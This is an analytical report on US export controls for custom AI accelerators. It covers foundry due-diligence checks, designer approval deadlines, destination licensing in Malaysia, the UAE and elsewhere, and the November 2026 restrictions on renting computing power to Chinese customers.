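BIS created authorized status for designers that it hadn't yet vetted. To qualify, a company must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which contain the United States, most of its allies and some other members of international export-control arrangements. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The company must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Singapore and the other four countries with the new licence requirement are in neither group, so a company headquartered in any of them needs full approval to use the first route.

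For each authorized designer, the foundry completes a form with 21 questions. Some are about whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website, has an invalid address, or makes claims about its size that public records contradict. Others are about whether its managers overlap with those of a company on a US screening list, whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and whether it has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. A "yes" that the foundry can't resolve is a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

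The form is better at detecting shell companies than at detecting established designers that order on someone else's behalf. Sophgo had a real business and would have passed many of the questions, though not the one about Chinese ownership. One question is whether the customer is overpaying "based on known market prices", which can be hard to answer for custom chips because a chip made for one operator may not have a market price.

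The foundry sends BIS the form every quarter, listing the chip's designer, the product names and the quantity sold. It doesn't have to report sales to approved designers. BIS gave foundries this job because the few that can make such chips serve a much larger number of designers.

### The deadline of 31 December 2026

From 13 April 2026, a designer was due to keep authorized status only if it had applied to become approved, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. The agency said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

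A designer that meets the conditions can therefore use authorized status until the end of 2026 without having applied. The 180 days run from the date of application, not from that deadline, so a company that applies on 31 December 2026 has until 29 June 2027. Read literally, the regulation gives no further time to a company that applied before early July 2026 and is still waiting for an answer, because its 180 days will already have passed. BIS can hardly have meant to penalise early applicants, but they should ask the agency what their status will be in January 2027.

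It is also unclear whether a company can still apply in 2027. The amended regulation grants the 180 days to any eligible designer that "has submitted an application", which would include a designer that applies late. But BIS states in its introduction to the extension that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026". The regulation's text should carry more weight, but a company can avoid the uncertainty by applying by that date.

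### What an AI laboratory has to do

Take an AI laboratory in California that is commissioning its first accelerator and isn't on the approved list. For now it can use authorized status, as long as it agrees to the reporting. To become approved, it sends BIS a request by email that describes:

- its structure and owners, including subsidiaries, joint ventures and any ties to governments or military organisations;
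- each advanced chip it expects to design, with the chip's performance, classification and intended uses;
- how it will keep the records that BIS requires.

Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a certificate of compliance, and the company must agree to let US officials inspect its sites. A committee of several government departments then decides. It considers the company's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent misuse of its computing resources, and how strict its home country's export controls are.

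A laboratory can qualify with "credible plans" even if it hasn't built a chip. If the committee refuses an application, the company faces no new licence requirement and can apply again. If the committee approves it, the company must report any important change, such as a new controlling owner, and BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

An American newcomer now risks less than it would have in January 2025. If its status lapses and its accelerator has too many transistors to pass the count, TSMC can still send the finished chips from Taiwan to the United States without a licence. But the newcomer could lose the manufacturing exception, which would be a problem if it wanted another company to mount the chips in servers in Malaysia or Thailand.

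### Who counts as the designer?

The foundry rule adds five definitions to the regulations, including those of a foundry and a packaging company, but it doesn't define a designer. This makes little difference for a GPU that Nvidia designs and sells itself, but with a custom chip, the operator and the design partner could each be considered the designer.

Which company counts as the designer matters when only one of the two is approved. That is rare among the largest operators. Google and Broadcom, for example, are both approved. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their joint accelerator programme in October 2025, they said OpenAI would design the chips and the two companies would develop them together. On that description OpenAI is the designer, and TSMC couldn't safely rely on Broadcom's approval alone.

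The rule requires quarterly reports to name both the designer of each chip and the company that bought it, so BIS seems to have expected that they would sometimes differ. BIS also refuses to approve companies with no experience or plans in chip design, because they "cannot attest to the performance specifications" of chips they didn't design. This suggests that by "designer" BIS means a company that knows from its own work how fast the chip is. Both a design partner that produced the whole layout and an operator that decided how many multiplying units to include would meet that test.

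If foundries checked only the design partner's status, a Chinese operator could hire an approved American firm and have it sign the data sheet. The partner would have reason not to sign a false one, because it would risk its own approval. But BIS wrote the rule to find out who is behind an order, and it would probably object if the check left out the operator. A careful foundry will ask about both companies and follow whichever company's status requires the stricter treatment.

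The same doubt affects the Singaporean operator with a Californian design partner. Suppose the chip were slow enough to fall outside 3A090. If the partner counts as the designer and is approved, TSMC can send the chip to Singapore based on the partner's data sheet. If the operator counts as the designer, it now needs either its own approval or a licence.

### Was BIS enforcing the rule?

For part of 2025 and 2026, foundries had reason to ask whether the presumption still had any legal effect. The foundry rule took its licence requirement from the section of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten days earlier. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a lawyer could argue that a foundry still had to presume a chip was in 3A090.a, but that in many cases the foundry no longer needed a licence as a result.

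In his August 2026 letter to BIS, Representative John Moolenaar questioned whether the rule remained in force, but the agency's conduct suggests that it did. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for authorized designers and said it was processing applications for approval, which would have been pointless if it had abandoned the scheme. It could have removed much of the doubt then by stating that the rule was still in force.

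### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption but leaves fewer ways to overcome it. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that neither packaging route is now available if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, certain countries. These are the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and the five that BIS added in November: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers have only the first route left, and BIS won't approve a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

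A hypothetical example is a modest inference chip with a TPP of 1,500, which is outside 3A090 whatever its performance density. The chip has no HBM. TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process with a die of 250 square millimetres, so the quick method gives about 22.5 billion transistors. An approved company in Taiwan packages the chips, which then go to the designer's home country.

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
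|---|---|---|
| Meta | Data sheet is enough; no licence | No change |
| US start-up, not on the approved list | Authorized status or transistor count; no licence | No change, and the count still works in 2027 |
| Singaporean company, not on the approved list | Transistor count; no licence | Must become approved or get a licence |
| Chinese company, not on the Entity List | Transistor count; no licence | Needs a licence and can't become approved |

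The chip is the same in every row, and its true performance would never require a licence under 3A090. If TSMC sent the Singaporean company's chips to a customer in Germany, the licence requirement for Singapore apparently wouldn't apply, because it depends on the destination. The restriction on Chinese companies would still apply if the Chinese designer were the buyer, because it depends on where the company is headquartered.

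It isn't obvious how officials should review the Chinese company's application. A chip made in Taiwan for Chinese televisions is unlikely to meet the conditions for case-by-case review, so the usual presumption of denial would probably apply. To approve the application, officials would need to set aside that presumption and judge the chip by its actual performance, but the foundry rule is based on the premise that performance claims are hard to trust.

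The packaging routes still matter for some designers elsewhere. A small German company that hasn't been approved may want TSMC to send its chips directly to a customer in Malaysia. Exporting 3A090.a chips to Malaysia now requires a licence, but because the designer is in Germany, a low transistor count still overcomes the presumption.

### The pauses at TSMC and Samsung

The Financial Times reported on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Two people familiar with TSMC's instructions told Reuters that the company had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtain US licences (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't use HBM or need advanced packaging.

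Those conditions seem stricter than the presumption requires, since it doesn't cover a 28-nanometre chip with ordinary flat transistors. TSMC may want to avoid making a slower part that another company could combine with fast memory. It has also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, large shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes through an intermediary in Europe, Japan or the United States.

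Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements. The claim is plausible because a 7-nanometre inference chip can be small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

The Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, and ByteDance as Samsung customers, according to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung has stopped only some of the chips for those two companies, and the number affected is unconfirmed. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also paused some non-Chinese developers' shipments while it checked whether they complied.

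The January 2025 rule did not exempt phone processors as a category, although some press accounts describe the closed route as an exemption for chips with non-AI uses, such as phone processors. These processors could avoid the presumption because they had few enough transistors. Xiaomi says its XRing O1, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors. It could have passed the old test, but a foundry must now presume that such a chip is meant for a data centre. No report identifies the XRing O1 as one of the paused products.

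박 reports that an industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the United States to license consumer phone chips, but warned that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. Published accounts from the first weeks don't show whether BIS has granted any of these licences or whether either foundry has resumed the affected shipments.

### Is the narrower rule worth its cost?

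The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the checks by citing "persistent efforts" by Chinese and other buyers to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also argued that companies based in D:5 countries could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. BIS says it made the November changes because it wants oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries. 이 describes the scheme the changes are meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

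The old rule left room for such a scheme because it counted transistors separately for each package. There is less public evidence that anyone used the scheme on a large scale. Two of the 16 entities that BIS added to the Entity List alongside the foundry rule in January 2025 were in Singapore, so the concern about the region has some basis. But Sophgo was a mainland Chinese company ordering under its own name, and its dies were too large to pass the transistor test.

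The checks mainly burden smaller companies. 이 notes that small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean and could lose work. A start-up in Singapore with a harmless chip now needs a US government review before it can take delivery at home, while a similar start-up in Germany doesn't. The approval process also favors companies BIS already knows, because the agency chose the first approved companies partly on their compliance history and their record of buying advanced chips, which a new company can't have.

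Industry had little chance to raise such problems in advance because BIS put the foundry rule into effect before inviting comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, filed its comments in March 2025, when foundries had already been following the rule for a month or more. BIS used the same procedure in November 2026, and this time the foundries first responded by stopping shipments. With advance notice, however, customers could have rushed orders through before the routes closed. A longer transition for chips already in production might have avoided some of the disruption without opening the routes to new designs.

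BIS could also restore the transistor count in a stricter form. A much lower limit, available only for packages without HBM, would free many television and car chips from review while keeping larger inference chips subject to it. It would help less with phone processors, which can have almost as many transistors as a useful AI chip. For those, officials would need evidence of what the chip does, such as tests by an independent laboratory.

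## Sending custom chips to data centres in other countries

After a foundry has checked a chip's designer and released the chip, the operator may still need a US licence to send it to a data centre in another country. For a powerful accelerator, this depends mainly on where the data centre is and where the operator has its headquarters. For example, if two companies with headquarters in different countries install identical chips in Malaysia, only one of them might need a licence.

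### Destinations since November 2026

The rules for a chip in 3A090.a, the stricter tier, now work roughly like this:

| Destination | Licence needed? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Nobody on grounds of nationality |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the shipper reports |
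| United Arab Emirates | Yes, apparently | UAE government agencies and companies on a BIS list |
| Everywhere else | No | Not applicable |

Groups A:5 and A:6 contain countries that BIS treats more favourably. Group D:5 had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the five countries in the second row because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS put the new requirement in a paragraph that had previously dealt only with the stricter tier, so the requirement may not apply to slower chips in 3A090.b.

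The other controls still apply to destinations in the last row. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Germany still needs a licence. So does a supplier who knows that a German data centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

### The exclusion for US companies

In the five countries, the exclusion covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Because BIS's summary joins the two conditions with "or", the US-based subsidiary of a Gulf or European group might qualify. BIS would probably object if the American headquarters existed only on paper.

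The rule amends part 743 of the regulations, which covers special reports. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. For a custom accelerator, that could be the contract manufacturer that ships the finished racks. The manufacturer knows how many racks it sent but may know little about who owns the operator, so the two companies should settle in their contract who collects the information and who files it. The exclusion applies only if the shipper meets the reporting requirements, so a missed report could turn a lawful shipment into an unlicensed one.

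The exclusion may not cover earlier stages of production, because a Taiwanese-owned server plant in Thailand isn't a US company, even if a US company owns every chip there. It therefore matters that BIS kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, the licence exception for production shipments, when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the exception.

The manufacturing exception applies only until production ends. For example, moving racks from a server plant in Malaysia to a data centre next door changes their use from manufacture to operation. This is an in-country transfer and needs a licence unless the operator qualifies for the US exclusion.

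### Three operators with the same chip

Three operators have each ordered an accelerator with a TPP of 10,000, which puts it in 3A090.a. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a contract manufacturer builds them into servers in Thailand. Each operator wants 10,000 chips in Malaysia, 10,000 in the UAE and 10,000 in Germany. The first operator is American and is on BIS's list of approved companies for the UAE. The second has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi and isn't on the list. The third is French. None has Chinese owners or sells much computing to Chinese companies.

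| Operator | Malaysia | UAE | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | No licence, but the shipper reports | No licence | No licence |
| Gulf | Licence | Licence or prior approval | No licence |
| French | Licence | Licence or prior approval | No licence |

All three can probably use the manufacturing exception to get their chips to Thailand, as long as each counts as an approved or authorized designer. The Gulf operator's position improved in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, because designers headquartered in that group can claim authorized status.

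In Malaysia, the American operator's main risk is its choice of local partner. If the operator rents space in a Malaysian company's building but owns and runs the racks, it is still the end user. If a joint venture owns the racks, the venture may have no US ultimate parent, and the exclusion becomes doubtful. Malaysia also has its own permit system.

The Gulf and French operators must apply for licences. As of August 2026, the regulations required applicants to state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy. Each site here has 10,000 chips of 10,000 TPP, for a total of 100 million TPP. The regulations encouraged applicants to support the figure in a letter of explanation. The letter matters more for a custom chip because officials may never have seen the chip. Part of this instruction concerned country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule, so applicants should check whether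 the November rule changed it.

Both operators should apply before ordering wafers, because a refusal could leave them with finished chips that nobody else can readily use.

In the UAE, the American operator can install its chips without a licence, and its approval extends to its subsidiaries. This exemption applies only if BIS has approved the ultimate consignee and every end user, so a local bank that bought the machines from the operator would need its own approval.

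The Gulf operator has no automatic right to its own chips at home. BIS has approved UAE government agencies, but the approval does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors. The operator can apply for an ordinary licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. The French operator's UAE subsidiary has the same two options.

None of the three needs a US licence to send chips to Germany. The Gulf operator can therefore put 10,000 chips in Frankfurt more easily than in Abu Dhabi. All three should still keep records of the chips' classification, ownership and customers, because they could need a licence if any of these changes.

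### When a move inside one company is a transfer

The French operator might later have too much capacity in Germany and too little in Malaysia. If it sends 2,000 chips to its Malaysian data centre, the shipment is a reexport and needs a licence, even though the owner and possibly the engineers stay the same. The American operator could make the same move without a licence, but somebody would have to file the report.

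Moving chips between two sites in Malaysia is usually simpler, because a new address alone changes neither the end user nor the end use. But a licence may name a particular building, and the operator has to follow the licence's conditions. The two sites may also belong to different subsidiaries, in which case the end user arguably changes even though the parent company doesn't.

A controlled transfer can take place without the chips leaving their racks. An operator might build a data centre for its own models and then rent spare capacity to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the remote-access control covers such a change of use, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. The control starts at 12 million TPP, so renting out just over 1,200 of the 10,000 chips at one of the sites above would reach that threshold.

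If the American operator sold the racks to a Malaysian group, the sale would clearly be a transfer. It is less clear whether selling the shares of its Malaysian subsidiary to that group would also be a transfer, because the chips and the subsidiary would stay where they were but the subsidiary would no longer have a US parent. The companies would be wise to ask BIS before completing a share sale.

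### Spares, repairs and returns

An operator with 10,000 accelerators in one place will regularly have to replace some of them. Section 740.10 of the export regulations contains an exception for servicing and replacement parts. Under this exception, a company can generally replace failed parts in lawfully exported equipment one for one. It can't use the exception to stockpile new spares abroad, but it can replenish spares that it was authorised to send with the original equipment.

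The French operator should therefore include spares in its first licence application for Malaysia. If it expects 300 failures over several years, it should ask for 10,300 chips. It also can't replace a failed accelerator with a next-generation one as a repair, because the newer chip would add performance that BIS hadn't reviewed. BIS kept the servicing exception open to advanced chips when it closed others in 2022, but companies should check its current limits before relying on it.

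A faulty chip is still a controlled item when it goes back for repair. Sending it from Malaysia to a packaging company in Taiwan is a reexport, but normally doesn't require a licence because Taiwan is not in a restricted group. Returning it to Malaysia does require a licence, unless the servicing exception or the US exclusion applies. Custom chips may need to be sent back more often than GPUs because few independent workshops can test them.

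Servicing can also be a problem when the original shipment was unlawful. BIS's May 2026 guidance let bona fide operators keep servicing chips they already had, but it didn't clearly allow them to put a new advanced chip in a server.

### Microsoft, Cerebras and G42

The Gulf was a test case for foreign AI data centres before BIS added the five countries. Until July 2026 the UAE belonged to Country Group D:4, so exporters needed a licence to send it advanced chips. US law keeps licence applications largely confidential, so outsiders know the terms mainly from what companies and officials have announced.

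Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and that further licences granted in September 2025 covered the equivalent of 60,400 more. It said the government had required strict cybersecurity and other safeguards. The licences were for Nvidia's GPUs, not Microsoft's own Maia accelerators, but the conditions concerned how Microsoft would run and protect its data centres, so they could apply equally well to a custom chip.

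Cerebras, a US company that makes each accelerator from most of a silicon wafer, told investors in 2024 that it needed export licences to ship systems to the UAE. Its largest customer was G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi. Several of the large computers Cerebras built with G42 were in the United States, so their hardware was not exported. CFIUS separately reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras.

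In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The announcement gave few details of those requirements. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's controls in individual cases, including the requirement that operators know their customers. If so, the rule is still one of the better guides to the conditions a Gulf operator will have to accept, even though BIS declined to enforce it.

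### The UAE's new status

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the country's defence partnership with the United States, a May 2025 agreement on AI cooperation, and its trade control system. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

This didn't open the UAE to all chips. Some press coverage described advanced computing hardware as licence-free, but Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule mostly widens access to licence exceptions. For AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted three kinds of recipient:

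- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

At least five of the eight American companies commission their own accelerators. They can also import other controlled equipment, such as thermal cameras to guard a data centre, under a separate exception. Anthropic was not on the original list and would have had to apply before installing its own chips there.

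G42's approval lasts just under nine months. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for authorisation if they haven't become US companies by April. The regulation itself provides only that their approval expires unless BIS gives notice, so becoming a US company may not be enough to keep it. If G42 did become a US company, it might also qualify for the exclusion that BIS created four months later in Malaysia and the other four countries.

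Other operators can ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, but the rule does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that few details of the process are available. BIS says it will consider the compliance records of applicants for the separate exception for military and other dual-use goods, but it gives no comparable test for chips.

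The rule's treatment of MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, drew political criticism. BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX favourably, but gave no specific reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, noted that MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. The financial link doesn't prove that the treatment was a favour, but the suspicion is hard to dispel without an explanation.

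The November 2026 rule raised a technical problem for the UAE by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS had based the UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips on that worldwide requirement. The UAE is no longer in D:4 and isn't one of the five added countries, and BIS's summary of the new rule doesn't mention the UAE.

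BIS had named the UAE in the separate licence requirement for 3A090.b chips. If it did not also name the UAE in the requirement for 3A090.a chips, an unapproved UAE company would need a licence for weaker chips but not for stronger ones, which BIS can't have intended. An exporter should check the current wording of section 742.6 and assume in the meantime that the 3A090.a requirement and the approved list both still apply.

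### Approving the operator instead of the shipment

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a programme to approve trusted data centres in advance through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Validated end users are foreign recipients that BIS has already examined, so exporters can send them specified goods without applying for a licence each time.

The review covers the operator and the country. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an applicant might have to give detailed information about its customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. For a custom chip, one long review could replace a series of applications, and the operator could then add servers as its factory orders arrived.

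The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the validated end user programme into universal and national categories. A *universal* validated end user could build data centres in many countries, while a *national* one had approval for particular locations and faced limits on total computing power. National applicants had to disclose relationships with government or military organisations in D:5 countries and Macau, according to the US Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

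BIS used the conditions for universal status to keep a close watch on chips after delivery. The text in CustomsMobile required operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could still demand a licence for the move. A company from an allied country also couldn't put more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of allied countries. If such a company had 100,000 of the accelerators in the example and no other advanced AI chips, it could have installed at most 25,000 of them across Malaysia, the UAE and other countries not on the list.

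These conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026. The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and amended the part that contains the programme, so universal and national status probably no longer exist. An operator that wants validated status should first ask BIS whether the simpler 2024 programme has reopened.

BIS can withdraw this kind of approval. It had long given validated status to factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, but in August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that status. A data-centre operator would have to consider that it could lose its status too before designing its supply chain around the programme.

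### The AI Diffusion Rule as history

The validated end-user changes were part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that made trade with close allies easier. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models.

The rule had three tiers. Close allies such as Germany were in the first, and China, the other D:5 countries and Macau were in the third. Almost everywhere else, including Malaysia and the UAE, was in the second. Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 high-end GPUs. Perkins Coie reported that a country could double its quota through commitments to the US government. The basic quota would have covered fewer than eight of the sites in the example, at 100 million TPP each.

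Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations, and Morgan Lewis warned in February 2026 that this administration or a later one could start to enforce it. Covington noted that BIS had neither repealed nor replaced the rule by July 2026. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 and brought back licence requirements for five of the countries that it had covered.

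### Long investments under short-lived rules

A custom accelerator takes years to design, so its operator has to guess what the export rules will be when the first servers are ready. An operator that began designing one for Malaysia in early 2024 would have seen BIS announce a licence requirement in January 2025, drop it that May and bring it back in November 2026 for everyone except US companies.

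Being unable to install chips in the planned country costs a company more if the chips are custom. A company that can't install its GPUs in Malaysia can try to sell them to another lawful buyer. The operator of a custom accelerator has few or no buyers and has also paid for the design. BIS's cost estimates don't capture this loss. BIS calculated that the UAE rule would mean about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950, a figure that covers the time spent on forms but not the cost of unused chips.

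An operator with sites in many countries can send the same chips elsewhere, because nothing in an accelerator's design ties it to one country. A company like Google could use chips meant for Malaysia in Germany or the United States. Its larger loss might be a half-built data centre. A Gulf operator is more exposed if most of its sites are in countries that require a licence. The evidence that changing rules deter investment consists mostly of lawyers' warnings rather than cancelled chips, though companies rarely announce projects they decided not to start.

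Rules based on trusted operators arguably favour custom chips. BIS wants to know who owns a chip, who uses it and where it is. This is fairly simple to establish when one company commissions the chip, owns it and runs it in its own building. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the November rule as adding much more scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres, and an operator supplying itself isn't making such a sale. The UAE's condition that BIS approve every end user is also easiest to meet when there is only one user.

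But these advantages come from the operator's situation, so they can apply to GPUs too. If Microsoft puts Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, it gets the same exclusion as it would for Maia. Custom chips seem to receive better treatment largely because the companies that commission most of them are American. The French operator in the example is the only user of its chip and has as much control over its data centre as its American competitor, but it still needs a licence for Malaysia and also faces the uncertainty about future rules.

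## Renting out computing power across borders

An operator that can't get a licence to install its accelerators in Malaysia can leave them in Germany and let customers in Malaysia use them over a network. The customers send programs and data to the chips and get back only the results. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in this way even if nobody could have sold them those chips without a licence.

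Rental matters more for custom accelerators than for GPUs because outside customers have had almost no other way to use them. Many firms sell or rent out Nvidia's chips, but outside customers have mostly used TPUs and Trainium through Google's and Amazon's own clouds. A custom chip may stay in one building for as long as it operates, even as its users change daily, so a rule based on shipments does little to control who uses it.

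### Why remote use was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how its rules apply to a particular situation. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing time transfers none of these. BIS similarly held that a foreign user could run software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the user couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

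Chips whose computing power was rented out across borders still needed any licence required to ship them to the data centre. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that its chips would be used to train a Chinese company's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The January 2026 policy on sales to China required buyers there to screen remote users, but only as a condition of getting the chips.

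The November 2026 rule still treats renting out computing time as a service, but it restricts the movement and transfer of chips that will be used to provide that service. An operator therefore needs a licence for the chips, although BIS is worried about the customer.

### Section 744.24 step by step

The new control, section 744.24, covers chips in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers and other equipment that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover chips outside 3A090, such as Nvidia's H20, no matter how many a Chinese company rents.

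A company needs a licence if it exports, reexports or transfers a covered item with "knowledge" that a data centre will use it to supply a significant volume of computing power to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A server maker that ships GPUs has to ask the data centre who its customers will be, but an operator that ships its own accelerators to its own cloud already has the customer list and would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

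"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' peak performance scores. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts both direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid the control by renting to a reseller it knows will serve a Chinese group.

An operator also has to add up the computing power across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They can be far apart as long as they are digitally linked. If restricted customers use 100 Ironwoods in each of four linked data centres, the operator has to count 400.

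The rules also cover changes of use after the chips are installed. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 500 Ironwoods from a data centre in Japan and Alibaba then buys the start-up. Even if the same people keep using the same chips, the customer now has a Chinese parent, so the data centre's owner or operator will probably need a licence to continue the service. It therefore has to keep checking who owns its customers after they sign.

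The control has no minimum US content, so an American chip is still covered inside a foreign server, however small its share of the server's price. Under other rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside US law if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, often up to 25%.

BIS will review licence applications for rentals case by case. It treats hardware sales more strictly, and a Chinese group that wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS may see rental as less risky because the owner keeps the chips and can cut off the customer.

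If Google knows that it will rent 400 Ironwoods in Singapore to ByteDance, it needs a licence under section 744.24. The exclusion for US companies in Singapore and the other four newly restricted countries doesn't remove this requirement. That exclusion depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The control doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes it as a restriction on "overseas data centers", and moving a chip between two American buildings is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country. Unless another rule applies, a Chinese company could apparently rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of TPUs in Oregon without its supplier getting a licence, but the supplier would need one if the TPUs were in Singapore.

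### Recommender systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations as an example.

The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which an operator may find hard to check. The same TPU can rank videos and later train a language model. An accelerator designed for recommendations, like Meta's second-generation MTIA, would be easier to assess because its slow memory makes it poorly suited to large language models. Operators renting out more flexible chips will probably need a contract that limits their use and a way to detect changes in workload.

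Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to restricted customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. A separate concession gives shipments already on their way 30 days, subject to conditions. The rest of the rule has applied since publication, although Garekar reported that all of it would take effect after 90 days.

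BIS says a data centre that misses the deadline could "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen a threat because its legal power over existing services is uncertain. If the chips, the customer and the use stay the same, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer. The threat is still serious for an operator that designs its own accelerators, because the operator could lose access to its own next-generation chip.

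### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

An operator can find the limit for its own accelerator by dividing 12,000,000 by the chip's TPP and rounding down:

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 325 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,160 | 595 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | 2,832 | 4,237 |

Google's largest Ironwood system, called a pod, links 9,216 chips and has about 340 million TPP. That is 28 times the limit, which is equivalent to about 325 chips. Google builds pods from blocks of 64 chips, so a Chinese customer could rent five blocks without taking the operator over the limit, but not six. Google also offers a 256-chip system, which is within the limit if restricted customers use nothing else in the linked data centres.

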